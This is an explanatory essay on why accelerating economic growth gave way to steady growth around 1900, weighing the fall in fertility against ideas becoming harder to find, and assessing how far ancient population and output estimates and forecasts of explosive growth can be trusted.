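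Galor and Weil derive the fall in fertility from a choice parents make between having more children and educating each of them better. When farming methods hardly change, children can learn all they need by watching their parents, so schooling is worth little. Schooling becomes more valuable when methods change quickly, because what the parents know goes out of date. The speed of technical change therefore triggers the shift to smaller families, whatever the level of income. Faster change also makes parents richer, so at first they can afford both more children and more schooling, and population growth rises before it falls.

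The English figures fit this sequence. Fertility in England and Wales peaked in 1871. Births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 then fell from 154 a year in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born just after 1800 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900.

*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 2001) models fertility on the assumption that raising children takes parents' time. When very poor parents earn a little more, they can afford to raise more children. As wages rise further, parents give up more pay for each hour away from work, and eventually this outweighs the extra income and they have fewer children. Jones calibrated the model to data going back to 25,000 BCE and found that the feedback between population and ideas was central to the industrial revolution but did not account for it alone. Institutions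 such as property rights, which improved the rewards for inventors, mattered at least as much.

These differences affect how much falling fertility weakened the feedback between population and technology. In Kremer's model, fewer births mean fewer potential inventors, and nothing offsets the loss. In Galor and Weil's, the smaller generation is better educated and each member contributes more to technology, which makes education more valuable. This feedback through education strengthens as the feedback through population size weakens. If their model is right, growth in research effort did not necessarily slow when birth rates fell.

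### Why growth would then be steady

Suppose that after the transition population grows at a rate n that no longer depends on output. The growth rate of technology is still L^λ/A^β. It stays constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, which means that λ times n must equal β times the growth rate of technology. So technology settles at a growth rate of:

λn/β

If technology grows faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the growing number of researchers can offset, and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the added researchers more than offset the rising difficulty, and growth speeds up. In this model, which economists call semi-endogenous, steady growth needs a steadily growing number of researchers because ideas get harder to find. Under the formula, halving population growth eventually halves technological growth, and a constant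 population eventually brings it close to zero.

At Robert Lucas's suggestion, Kremer worked out which constants would fit both eras. He assumed that technology grows at 2% a year and population at 1% in the modern era, and that population growth was proportional to population in the earlier one, with θ at one-third. These assumptions require β to be 0.6 and λ to be 1.2. The ratio of λ to β is 2, well above θ, so the condition for acceleration holds as long as output determines population. The same constants give accelerating growth before the transition and steady growth after it, so the slowdown requires a change in how fertility responds to rising income but no change in how research works.

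Defenders of the loop therefore count the break in its favour. The end of acceleration should have surprised someone who thought the hyperbola was a law of nature, but not someone who thought acceleration depended on output producing more people. Davidson dates the break in that link to about 1880 and notes that growth at the frontier stopped rising soon afterwards. Machines and technology remained accumulable inputs, meaning that their stocks grow when output grows. But Davidson argues that without people in the loop, the returns to those two inputs were too weak to keep growth accelerating.

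The match is less impressive than a successful forecast, because economists built all these models long after fertility had fallen, and Kremer chose the two constants to fit the two facts they explain. The fitted constants also imply that growth should approach its steady rate very slowly. If technology was growing at 1% a year when the link broke, and population grew at 1% from then on, technology growth would take about 180 years to reach 1.8%. On those numbers, the acceleration should have faded gradually through the twentieth century and beyond. Growth could have leveled off within a generation only if it was already close to its final rate in 1900 or if the number of researchers was growing much faster than the population.

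### Was the fall in fertility early enough and wide enough?

Fertility peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875, so it began falling before growth at the frontier levelled off. But the effect had little time to build up. The first small generation to reach working age barely changes the number of working inventors, most of whom were born decades earlier.

The United States is harder to explain. Its population growth has fallen fourfold since the 1820s. If American technology depended only on Americans, the formula implies that technology growth should eventually fall fourfold too, but income per person has risen steadily, with no sign of such a slowdown. Roodman raises this as an objection to the idea that population growth sustains steady economic growth. Slow adjustment can explain some of the discrepancy. Americans also used ideas from Europe and later from Asia, so the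 relevant population was larger than their own.

However, if we count people in other countries, the date is a problem again, because world population growth kept rising until 1968. Galor (2012) says the demographic transition has swept the world since the end of the nineteenth century, but in 1950 the world still had 3.78 births a year per 100 people, more than twice the 2025 figure of 1.71. New medicines were still increasing the population, so the part of the old loop that led from ideas to more people was working while growth at the frontier was flat.

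A plausible reply is that most of these people had no chance to do research, but Kremer's evidence for the earlier period is based on the whole world's population, including peasants who had no contact with inventors. Counting everyone before 1900 but mainly educated people in rich countries afterwards makes the theory more flexible than the version that fitted the long record, so the record supports it less.

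### Falling birth rates and rising output per worker

Recent evidence seems to point the other way. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) compared birth rates in 107 countries in 1950 with economic growth between 1970 and 2020, when people born around 1950 were working. Countries with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 had about 26% higher output per working-age adult by 2020. Lower birth rates had no detectable effect on total output, even though they meant fewer workers.

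Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to a scarcity of young workers, which leads firms to adopt labour-saving machines and methods. Countries with lower birth rates had faster growth in total factor productivity, and a larger share of their patents was in fields such as computing. They also checked this explanation against deaths in the Second World War. Military deaths, which fell mostly on young men, predicted higher income per person four decades later, while civilian deaths predicted lower income. This suggests that income rose because young workers were scarce, not because the population was smaller.

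The economics blogger Noah Smith doubts the comparison between countries because the effect shrinks as the researchers control for other differences. When they control for education, urbanisation and region, the 26% falls to about 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although some of their other specifications hold up better. Smith also objects to treating the result for total output as proof of no effect. The estimate is so imprecise that a birth rate lower by one per 100 could have been associated with total output anywhere from about 22% lower to 30% higher.

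Even a precise estimate would not test the ideas feedback loop, because Acemoglu and colleagues compare countries over the same years. If fewer births in Korea meant fewer Korean inventors, the world's stock of ideas would grow slightly more slowly. That would lower growth everywhere, including in Brazil and Germany, so the loss would not show up in the comparison. Kremer made the same point with Belgium and Zaire. Belgium had fewer people but was richer, because it was better at using technology that the whole world had invented. Smith finds the same problem in Acemoglu and colleagues' comparison of local labour markets within the United States, since a company that patents a robot in Boston can use it in Gary, Indiana.

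The scarcity effect could still matter to the loop if it made people invent more in total. The patent results do not show that, because they concern the share of patents in labour-saving fields, which can rise even if the total number of patents falls. Higher productivity in one country does not show it either, because it may come from adopting other countries' inventions. Kremer's isolated regions avoid this problem, since Tasmanians could not copy Eurasian inventions. But no large population has been that isolated since Europeans reached the Americas and Australia, so nobody can repeat the comparison with modern birth rates.

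## Did falling fertility end the acceleration, or did ideas get harder to find?

Critics of the demographic explanation point out that research did not run short of people. US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or about 4.3% a year, twice as fast as world population grew at its peak. Productivity growth did not rise with it, and by the 2000s was little more than half its 1930s rate. If more people looking for ideas sped up growth before 1900, the same should have happened when research effort grew this quickly.

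On this account, birth rates hardly mattered. Families had fewer children, but rich countries more than made up for it by moving a growing share of their workers into research, and newly rich countries such as Japan added their own researchers. The loop broke at the next step, where more research effort stopped producing faster growth because ideas had become harder to find. If so, a new supply of researchers would not necessarily bring the acceleration back.

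### How much harder have ideas become?

The main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) that was later published in the *American Economic Review* (2020). They measured the results of research by the growth of total factor productivity, averaged over each decade. To measure research effort, they divided US spending on research and other intellectual property, including software, books and films, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives roughly the number of skilled people the money could hire.

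Dividing research spending by earnings shows why higher output does not automatically produce more research. If a country's income per person, research budget and scientists' pay all double, it can hire no more scientists than before. The number of scientists can rise only if the population grows or a larger share of it does research.

This paper defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by research effort. This measure fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, mostly because research effort rose 23-fold without speeding up growth, and partly because growth slowed. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the United States had to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

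National totals could be misleading, though. If the economy keeps adding new products, each with its own research team, total research effort can rise while the number of researchers per product and each team's results stay the same. So Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual technologies. Their results in the 2017 version of the paper include estimates of research difficulty (β).

| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
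|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | not comparable |
| Cancer survival | 1975–2006 | −0.6% to −5.7% | not comparable |
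| Heart disease survival | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% | not comparable |

The ranges for crops come from two versions of the calculation, and those for diseases come from counting either scientific publications or clinical trials as the research input. Research productivity rose in one version for cotton, and in some cancer research it rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. But the general pattern is a clear decline, and Boeing and Hünermund (2020) found it again in three decades of data on firms in China and Germany.

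Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, yet chips have one of the lowest values of β in the table. β compares the fall in research productivity with the progress made. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by 7% a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Chip research got harder quickly because chips improved so quickly. In the economy as a whole, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year, which means much steeper diminishing returns.

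### Why more researchers brought no more growth

In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, β is zero, so a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate, and doubling that number doubles the rate. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that this could not be right, since research effort had grown enormously and the growth rate had not risen. He proposed the semi-endogenous model, in which growth depends on the growth rate of research effort rather than its level. With λ at 1, productivity growth settles at the growth rate of research effort divided by β.

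The published estimate of β for the US economy is about 3.1. Dividing 4.3% by 3.1 gives productivity growth of about 1.4% a year, close to the actual rate. This match is not an independent test, because β was chosen to fit the same data. With β at 3.1, each time productivity doubles, the next 1% gain takes nearly nine times as much research effort.

The formula also weakens the critics' argument. With any β above zero, steadily growing research effort gives only steady productivity growth, so a 23-fold rise in effort need not make growth accelerate. To double productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.8% a year, research effort would have had to grow by 8.7% a year, doubling every eight years. For growth to keep accelerating, the growth rate of research effort has to keep rising too. According to the demographic explanation, that rise ended when more output stopped leading to more people.

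Slow adjustment to the steady growth rate is a problem for the demographic explanation, but fast-growing research effort can shorten it. If effort grows at 4.3% a year, growth that starts at half its steady rate reaches 90% of that rate in about 50 years, instead of well over a century. However, the measurements of research effort start in the 1930s, so they cannot show that effort was already growing this fast when frontier growth levelled off around 1900.

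### Are ideas really harder to find?

Some of the disagreement is about whether to measure progress in absolute or percentage terms. The OECD gives the example of US corn between 1980 and 2008. Agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, but this meant that percentage growth slowed from 1.5% a year to 1%. Corn research therefore became less productive if judged by percentage growth, but not if judged by bushels added. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a similar point about chips. After 25 doublings, the next one adds over 30 million times as many transistors as the first did, so it is not surprising that it takes more researchers.

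Bloom and colleagues largely concede this, suggesting that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentages are the right units for explaining the end of the acceleration, because the percentage growth rate is what stopped rising. For the economy as a whole, the absolute gain per researcher falls too. Equal effort would produce equal absolute gains if β were 1, but with β at 3.1, the gain falls by about three-quarters each time productivity doubles.

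*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. Bloom and colleagues infer the number of new ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues instead counted patents, using records of all US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose. Within the same firm, a 10% rise in research spending went with about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by 2016. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The growth left over after accounting for patents fell, which suggests that something other than a lack of ideas was holding firms back.

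Patents are an imperfect count of ideas. Many useful discoveries are never patented, and firms may patent smaller advances than they used to. Fort and colleagues address the second problem by showing that measures of patent quality, such as citations by other firms, also rose. They acknowledge that each firm may now gain less from other firms' ideas. If so, a weaker ideas feedback loop would explain part of the leftover decline, since that loop depends on inventions being useful to everyone, not only to the firm that made them.

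If they are right, the usual estimate of β is too high because it includes the effects of regulation, weaker competition or other obstacles. That would be evidence against ideas getting harder to find as the cause of the break, but it wouldn't prove that falling fertility was the cause. Their data also start about 75 years after growth at the frontier stopped accelerating.

### The slowdown after 1973

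US productivity growth fell after 1973, recovered between 1996 and 2004, and then fell again. The economists Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen both think the easy discoveries have run out. Gordon regards the recovery as a temporary effect of computers and the internet, and expects growth at best to return to its 1973–1996 rate. Cowen expects new easy discoveries eventually. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the debate, contrasts Gordon's view that progress has reached a natural end with Cowen's view that the slowdown is a passing phase.

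A less dramatic explanation, based on the semi-endogenous formula, is that research effort itself has been growing more slowly. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, effort rose by a factor of about 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s, or roughly 2.5% a year. Fort and colleagues report that research spending has tripled since 1977, which is a little under 3% a year. Dividing these rates by 3.1 gives long-run productivity growth of 0.8% to 0.9%, well below the 1.4% that the same calculation gives for average effort growth since the 1930s. Both theories of the break are therefore consistent with the slowdown, because growth needs ever more researchers as ideas get harder to find, and slower population growth makes those researchers harder to supply.

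Growth in income per person would probably have slowed more without several gains that can happen only once. Americans stayed in school longer, and women and Black Americans entered professions that had excluded them. Davidson cites an estimate by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues that this better use of talent accounts for 20–40% of growth in output per person over about half a century. John Fernald and Charles Jones, whom Davidson also cites, attribute 58% of growth since 1950 to the rising share of people in research and another 20% to education. The two sets of estimates use different methods and overlap, so they can't be added together. A later calculation by Jones, reported in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, attributes 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of annual US growth since the 1950s to temporary sources. Neither the share of people in research nor years of schooling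 can rise indefinitely.

Mismeasurement might explain part of the slowdown. Statisticians struggle to value new products and free services, so official figures may understate recent growth. But they have the same trouble valuing railways, electric light and antibiotics. Mismeasurement could explain the whole slowdown only if the error were much larger now than when those were new.

None of this can explain why growth first stopped accelerating, because frontier growth had levelled off some seventy years before 1973. But the slowdown does suggest that growth doesn't naturally settle at 2% a year, and that its steadiness in the century after 1900 depended on a rapid expansion of research and education that is now losing pace.

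### Changing one cause at a time

Davidson tests the two explanations by asking what standard growth models predict if only one of them is true. Jones's 2001 model of long-run growth gives a β of 0.5, while Bloom and colleagues estimate about 3 for the twentieth century. Davidson combines each estimate with two alternative assumptions about population, either that it rises with output, as it did in farming societies, or that it grows independently of output.

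| | Mild diminishing returns (β = 0.5) | Steep diminishing returns (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Population rises with output | growth accelerates | growth accelerates if land's share is below one-third |
| Population grows 1% a year regardless of output | growth settles at 2% a year | growth settles at about 0.3% a year |

Whether growth accelerates depends on whether higher output leads to larger populations. If it still did, growth would have kept rising even with ideas as hard to find as they now seem to be, because research effort would have grown ever faster, enough to offset the difficulty. Without that link, growth would have stopped rising even if ideas were as easy to find as in the earlier estimate. Steeper diminishing returns mainly lower the steady rate that growth eventually reaches. Davidson concludes that the demographic transition was the crucial change, and puts the probability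 that population growth is the ultimate source of the steady growth since then at about 75%.

The top right cell is less certain than the others. In Kremer's model, growth accelerates when the scale exponent B is positive. B equals λ − βθ, where θ is land's share. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, B is 0.69 if θ is one-tenth, 0.38 if it is one-fifth, and slightly below zero if it is one-third. At one-third, Kremer's generous figure for farming societies, ideas getting harder to find would have been enough to end the acceleration. Davidson's conclusion is safer for an industrial economy, where land matters much less.

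However, if β had been 3.1 throughout history and land's share one-third, growth could not have accelerated in farming societies. Roodman's method gives a B of about 0.5 for population. Matching that with a β of 3.1 requires land's share to be about 0.16, half of Kremer's figure. So either land mattered less than Kremer supposed, or the rate at which ideas get harder to find rose in the modern era. The second possibility would partly support the critics, but the change would have had to come at the right time to explain the break, and no measurements of research effort go back far enough to show whether it did.

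Whether falling fertility could have ended the acceleration also depends on the model. In another of Roodman's models, output goes into machines and technology as well as people. Fitted to data since 10,000 BCE, it gives diminishing returns so mild that machines and technology alone would keep growth accelerating, so falling fertility could not have stopped it. Davidson rejects this estimate because growth has been steady for 120 years, and suggests that the estimate may reflect one-off improvements such as better institutions for research. Fitted only to data since 1000 CE, the model gives more steeply diminishing returns, and growth becomes steady once population stops responding to output. Choosing the estimate that matches recent steady growth is reasonable for forecasting, but using it to explain why the acceleration ended is circular.

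All these models also assume that growth comes from people having ideas. They can be used to compare fertility with research difficulty, but they are of little use for assessing other kinds of explanation, such as changes in institutions. Of the two explanations they cover, Davidson's emphasis on fertility is better supported, because the change in fertility behaviour is well documented and is enough to stop the acceleration in most versions of the models. Rising research difficulty is also needed to explain why such a large expansion of research left growth no higher.

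### Why is steady growth so hard to explain?

A theory of the break has to explain both why growth stopped accelerating and why it then stayed so steady. This is difficult. In Romer's model, steady growth requires β to be exactly zero, which economists call a knife-edge condition. With a constant number of researchers, growth eventually fades away if β is slightly above zero and accelerates towards infinity if β is slightly below.

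There is no obvious reason for β to be exactly zero. New knowledge makes some research easier, as computers did, but research also gets harder as the easiest discoveries run out. The two effects are largely unrelated, so it would be a coincidence if they cancelled exactly. Robert Solow said of a similar model that one would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck. Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of growth models needs some exact condition like this, though some such conditions are less implausible than others.

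Small departures from the knife-edge change growth only modestly over a century. If growth starts at 2% a year and the number of researchers stays constant, a β of 0.1 lowers growth to about 1.7% after a hundred years. A β of −0.1 raises it to 2.5%, and growth would not become infinite until year 500. A century of steady growth therefore could not distinguish an exact balance from an approximate one. Romer's model fails instead because the number of researchers was not constant.

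Semi-endogenous models also need a special condition for steady growth, but it applies to people rather than ideas, since research effort must grow at a constant rate. This is easier to believe, as Jones has argued, because a population grows at a constant percentage rate if family size stays the same. But family size has changed, and so has the share of people in research. US growth may have been steady in good part because these changes offset each other.

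In 2020 Pietro Peretto proposed a model that he says needs no such coincidence. Research within each firm has increasing returns, which by themselves would make growth explode. But growth also attracts new firms, which spread research over more products and reduce the amount each firm does by exactly enough to prevent acceleration. If modern economies work this way, growth could have stopped accelerating for reasons that involve neither birth rates nor ideas getting harder to find.

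Davidson doubts the model's explanation of steady growth. The model implies that a ban on new firms would lead to infinite output in finite time, and that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, although a few large companies dominate many industries. It may also depend on a hidden knife-edge condition, that each firm's fixed costs rise in exact proportion to its technology. Peretto told Davidson that growth would not be exponential if fixed costs rose with technology to the power 0.9 instead. The model still shows how competition might hold growth steady, but the century of steady growth lacks a fully convincing explanation. For this reason, Davidson gives only about a 25% chance that frontier income per person will continue to grow at 2% until 2100 if population growth slows.

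### What happens if the population shrinks?

If growth depends on a growing number of researchers, falling fertility could eventually stop it. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, notes that women in high-income countries were having about 1.7 children on average in the UN's 2019 figures, too few to keep a population constant. Most earlier models had assumed a constant or growing population.

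The difference between a constant and a shrinking population is larger than it looks. A constant population goes on finding ideas, so living standards rise without limit, though ever more slowly. When the population shrinks by a constant percentage each year, the flow of ideas dries up before living standards can rise beyond a certain level. Jones gives the ceiling on productivity as:

final level = current level × (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

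Here g is the current growth rate of productivity and η is the annual rate at which the population shrinks. If both are 1%, β is 3 and λ is 1, the expression in brackets is 4, and its cube root is about 1.6. Productivity and income per person therefore never rise more than 60% above today's level. If β is 2 and λ is three-quarters, which Jones considers about equally consistent with the evidence, the limit is about 90%. With the first set of values, growth falls from 1% a year to less than 0.3% within fifty years.

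Even if ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0, as in Romer's model), income still stops growing at about 2.7 times its current level, because there are fewer and fewer people to have ideas. Jones calls this result the "Empty Planet". When he lets parents choose how many children to have, even the best policy may no longer restore growth if the government waits too long to encourage larger families.

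Research does not have to shrink as soon as the population does. In the past, many talented people in China and India, and many women everywhere, had little chance to become researchers. Bringing more people from these groups into research could sustain growth for a long time, although this too is a one-time gain.

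## How far can estimates of ancient population and output be trusted?

Few countries held a census before the nineteenth century, so almost every earlier figure in the long series is an estimate, and most of those for years before 1500 are little better than guesses. These estimates are good enough to show that growth used to be far slower than it is now, but they are much weaker evidence that the growth rate rose steadily for thousands of years, as hyperbolic growth requires.

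### Where the population figures come from

For the time before farming, Kremer and Roodman both rely on the ecologist Edward Deevey, who in 1960 estimated that there were 125,000 humans in one million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. The figure for 300,000 BCE comes from multiplying a guess at the number of people per square kilometre by the area they lived in. Newer figures are not obviously better. The economist Robin Hanson preferred a 1984 paper that gave half a million people for the period from one million to 500,000 BCE, but when Roodman multiplied that paper's density by its area, he got 9.65 million.

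For population from 10,000 BCE onwards, Kremer and Roodman both use the *Atlas of World Population History*, a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones told readers that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They admitted that there was almost no evidence for Germany's population before the late Middle Ages and none for north-west Africa's before the nineteenth century, but gave earlier figures for both. Their figures for Burma start in 400 BCE, though the evidence they had was a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871.

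Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, reconstructs how McEvedy and Jones filled the gaps in their population data. The sound method is to start from the first good census and work backwards using records of births, deaths and migration, but those records rarely exist. So McEvedy and Jones often gave similar countries the same growth rate, or judged how many people a country's economy could have supported. In their figures, 35% of countries exactly double their population between 1 CE and 1000 CE, and Afghanistan has half as many people as Iran in every year before 1900.

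For England and Wales, the historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield did work back from a census. They found that the population grew 0.5% a year between 1600 and 1650, then fell slightly over the next fifty years. The atlas shows growth of about 0.3% a year in both periods.

Guinnane mainly criticises economists who use the atlas to compare countries, whereas the argument about hyperbolic growth uses world totals. Errors in country estimates partly cancel in a world total if they are independent, but they cancel less when the compilers have applied one country's growth rate to its neighbours.

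Copied figures also make results look more certain than they are. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian used the atlas to estimate how much the potato raised population in the Old World. Three-quarters of their African observations came from splitting regional totals into countries, which adds no information. When Guinnane removed those observations, the estimated effect fell only slightly, but the margin of error grew by half and the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

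Other published world totals give the atlas less support than they seem to, because their compilers mostly worked from one another's figures. *Historical Population Estimates* (Caldwell and Schindlmayr 2002) traces the consensus about growth after 1650 largely to one scholar, Walter Willcox, whose work later writers modified and the United Nations endorsed. Willcox particularly wanted to show that population grew in the seventeenth century, as evidence of the global impact of European expansion, and Caldwell and Schindlmayr think this probably influenced the estimates.

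The HYDE database, which climate researchers use, draws on McEvedy and Jones, Maddison (who borrowed from McEvedy and Jones), and a third author who seems to have copied the French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben. Roodman found no sign that HYDE adds new information. Its compilers give error ranges of 1% either way in 2000, 5% in 1900, 25% in 1700, 75% in 1 CE and 100% in 10,000 BCE, but they do not say how likely the true figure is to fall within those ranges.

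Because of this copying, the three other compilations in which Kremer found growth rising with population are not independent confirmations.

### How much one number can change

A U.S. Census Bureau table lists estimates of world population in 1 CE from 170 million, by McEvedy and Jones, to 400 million. For 1000 CE, McEvedy and Jones explained that a figure 100 million below the accepted one fitted better on the rising curve that they said everyone accepted for population growth. Caldwell and Schindlmayr call this a dangerous circularity, because anyone who then fits a curve to the figures is partly recovering the curve used to produce them.

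The choice makes a large difference to growth over the next thousand years.

| Estimate | 1 CE, millions | 1000 CE, millions | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 | 265 | 0.044% |
| Biraben | 255 | 254 | about zero |
| United Nations, 1999 | 300 | 310 | 0.003% |

Between 1 and 1000 CE, population grew at a rate that would double it in about 1,600 years by McEvedy and Jones's estimates, but in about 21,000 years by the UN's. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the figures for 1 CE. Combining the UN's 300 million for 1 CE with McEvedy and Jones's 265 million for 1000 CE would even suggest that population shrank.

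A higher figure for 1 CE also implies faster growth before then. McEvedy and Jones estimate the population in 1000 BCE at 50 million. Reaching 170 million by 1 CE would have required average growth of 0.12% a year, and reaching 300 million would have required 0.18%. Using the higher figure changes a moderate slowdown into a boom followed by a thousand years of stagnation.

Guinnane thinks McEvedy and Jones wanted population to grow at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. That would hide acceleration, so it is not obvious that they biased the record towards a hyperbola. Smoothing is a more serious problem. Biraben complained that most authors get round the uncertainty about ancient times by assuming more or less regular growth. His own series has the population falling from 256 million in 200 CE to 206 million in 400 CE, while McEvedy and Jones have it steady at 190 million. If real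 populations rose and fell like that, any smooth curve will fit the atlas's estimates better than it would fit the true populations.

### How economists estimated ancient output

Gross world product is population multiplied by income per head, so errors in either estimate carry over into the output series. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), only two attempts to estimate gross world product over the long run came close to best practice. One is Maddison's, which other researchers have continued, and the other is by the economist Brad De Long.

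Maddison put average world income at $467 a year in 1 CE, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, in 1990 dollars. These figures are close to the $400 that Roodman uses for bare subsistence. For much of the world, Maddison's early output figures are an assumed income near subsistence multiplied by a guessed population. Maddison took most of the populations from McEvedy and Jones. He changed only 23% of their country figures for 1000 CE, though some changes were large, such as a doubling for Peru. For Africa, he preferred their estimates to earlier ones because they assumed more dynamic growth, so his view of the African economy helped determine the data on it.

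Guinnane reports that the economic historian Gregory Clark, reviewing one of Maddison's later books, called McEvedy and Jones's figures before 1820 "largely a work of imagination". That is fair for many countries, but it goes too far for the general level of income, for which there is some physical evidence. Skeletons show that men in farming societies before industry averaged about 63 inches tall, against 69 inches both today and before farming. De Long, in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), cites this as a sign of severe poverty and notes that heights show no consistent trend between the start of farming and the industrial age. It is therefore reasonable to assume that income was near subsistence for most of the period. Under that assumption, the output series is mostly the population series multiplied by a roughly constant income per person.

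Income matters more after 1000, and historians have revised Maddison's estimates of it. The economic historian Emanuele Felice, quoted in Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, reports that European income per person in 1500 was above $1,000, where Maddison estimated $771. The revision adds about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth between 1000 and 1500 and subtracts nearly 0.09 points between 1500 and 1800. These changes are large because growth was then a few tenths of a per cent at most, and they make Europe's acceleration more gradual than Maddison's figures suggested.

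### De Long's series and its circularity

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, had Maddison's income figures only back to 1820. To go further back, De Long noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income was higher. Each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. Following Malthus, De Long assumed that the same relation had always held, and used it in reverse to infer income from population growth:

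income per head ≈ $340 + $1,165 × population growth in % a year

De Long infers an income of $404 for 1 CE from population growth of about 0.055% a year. The population figures come from Kremer, who took most of them from McEvedy and Jones. De Long's preferred version adds an extra fourfold rise in income since 1800 to allow for new kinds of goods. Roodman leaves out this adjustment because goods also improved before 1800.

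De Long calculated his output series before 1820 from population alone, assuming that higher income makes population grow faster. Using the series to test a growth theory that includes the same assumption is therefore circular. De Long was open about this method, writing in the 2014 version that, lacking data, "we can make data up out of thin air" by such inferences.

De Long's inferences did not match Maddison's later estimates well. Maddison has income falling slightly between 1 CE and 1000 CE, while De Long's method has it rising from $404 to $494. Roodman also doubts that a relationship from the century when the world was escaping subsistence applies to earlier millennia.

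The circularity has only a limited effect, though, because most of the acceleration in the series comes from the population guesses. Between 10,000 BCE and 1800, De Long's inferred income per person only about doubles (without the adjustment for new goods), while population rises 225-fold. De Long also provides a version that avoids the circularity by holding income constant before 1500.

Most of the series in this debate share the same few sources.

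| Series | Population before 1500 | Income per head before 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Deevey, then McEvedy and Jones | none |
| Maddison | mostly McEvedy and Jones | mostly assumed to be near subsistence |
| De Long | Kremer | inferred from population growth |
| Roodman | Deevey, then McEvedy and Jones | Maddison, with gaps filled using population |

To fill the gaps between Maddison's dates, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer. Our World in Data's chart of world output takes its pre-1820 growth rates from Maddison's database. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses De Long's series to argue that the past is consistent with very large future increases in growth. Its estimates imply a scale exponent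 (B) of 0.5 to 0.75. Roodman's preferred value of 0.55 falls in that range, but this is weak confirmation because both used the same atlas.

### Do the errors change the forecast date?

Roodman tested this by changing all the output figures together, using HYDE's error ranges. One run lowered the figure for 10,000 BCE by 63% and the one for 1 CE by about half, with smaller cuts nearer the present. Lower ancient figures mean faster past growth and therefore less acceleration. B fell from 0.55 to 0.49, and the median year for infinite output moved from 2047 to 2050. The other run raised the figures in the same way, which gave a B of 0.62 and a median of 2043.

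The date hardly moves because the ancient figures affect it mainly through B, and B does not change much. On a smooth hyperbola, the number of years left is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. Roodman's curve was growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019, which leaves 28 years if B is 0.55, 31 if it is 0.49 and 25 if it is 0.62. The mismatch with recent data affects the date far more than errors in the ancient data do, since replacing the curve's 6.5% with the actual growth rate of about 3% would add more than thirty years.

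De Long's figures had a larger effect. They end in 2000, so Roodman ended the preferred series there too before comparing the two. Switching to De Long's series lowered B from 0.60 to 0.52 and moved the median year from 2031 to 2022. Davidson says each of Roodman's tests changed the date by less than five years, but this one changed it by nine.

Davidson tried leaving out the oldest data. The table shows the median year in which growth passes 30%, for Roodman's model and for one of Davidson's own. Davidson's model starts from the actual recent growth rate and picks future changes in growth at random from past changes, with recent changes more likely to be picked.

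| First year of data | Roodman's model | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 2000 BCE | 2046 | 2090 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 CE | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 CE | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 CE | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 CE | 2213 | 2302 |

Explosive growth by 2100 is more likely than not in both models if the data start in 1300 or earlier, but not if they start in 1600. Shorter series give the slowdown since 1950 more influence. Roodman's model fits the last three series poorly, and Davidson warns that small changes could move those dates by decades.

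Leaving the thousand years after 1 CE out of the data moves the date in Roodman's model by forty years, so the date depends heavily on growth having been slow in that period. The three rival population estimates agree that it was. The fastest growth among them, from McEvedy and Jones, is only 0.044% a year.

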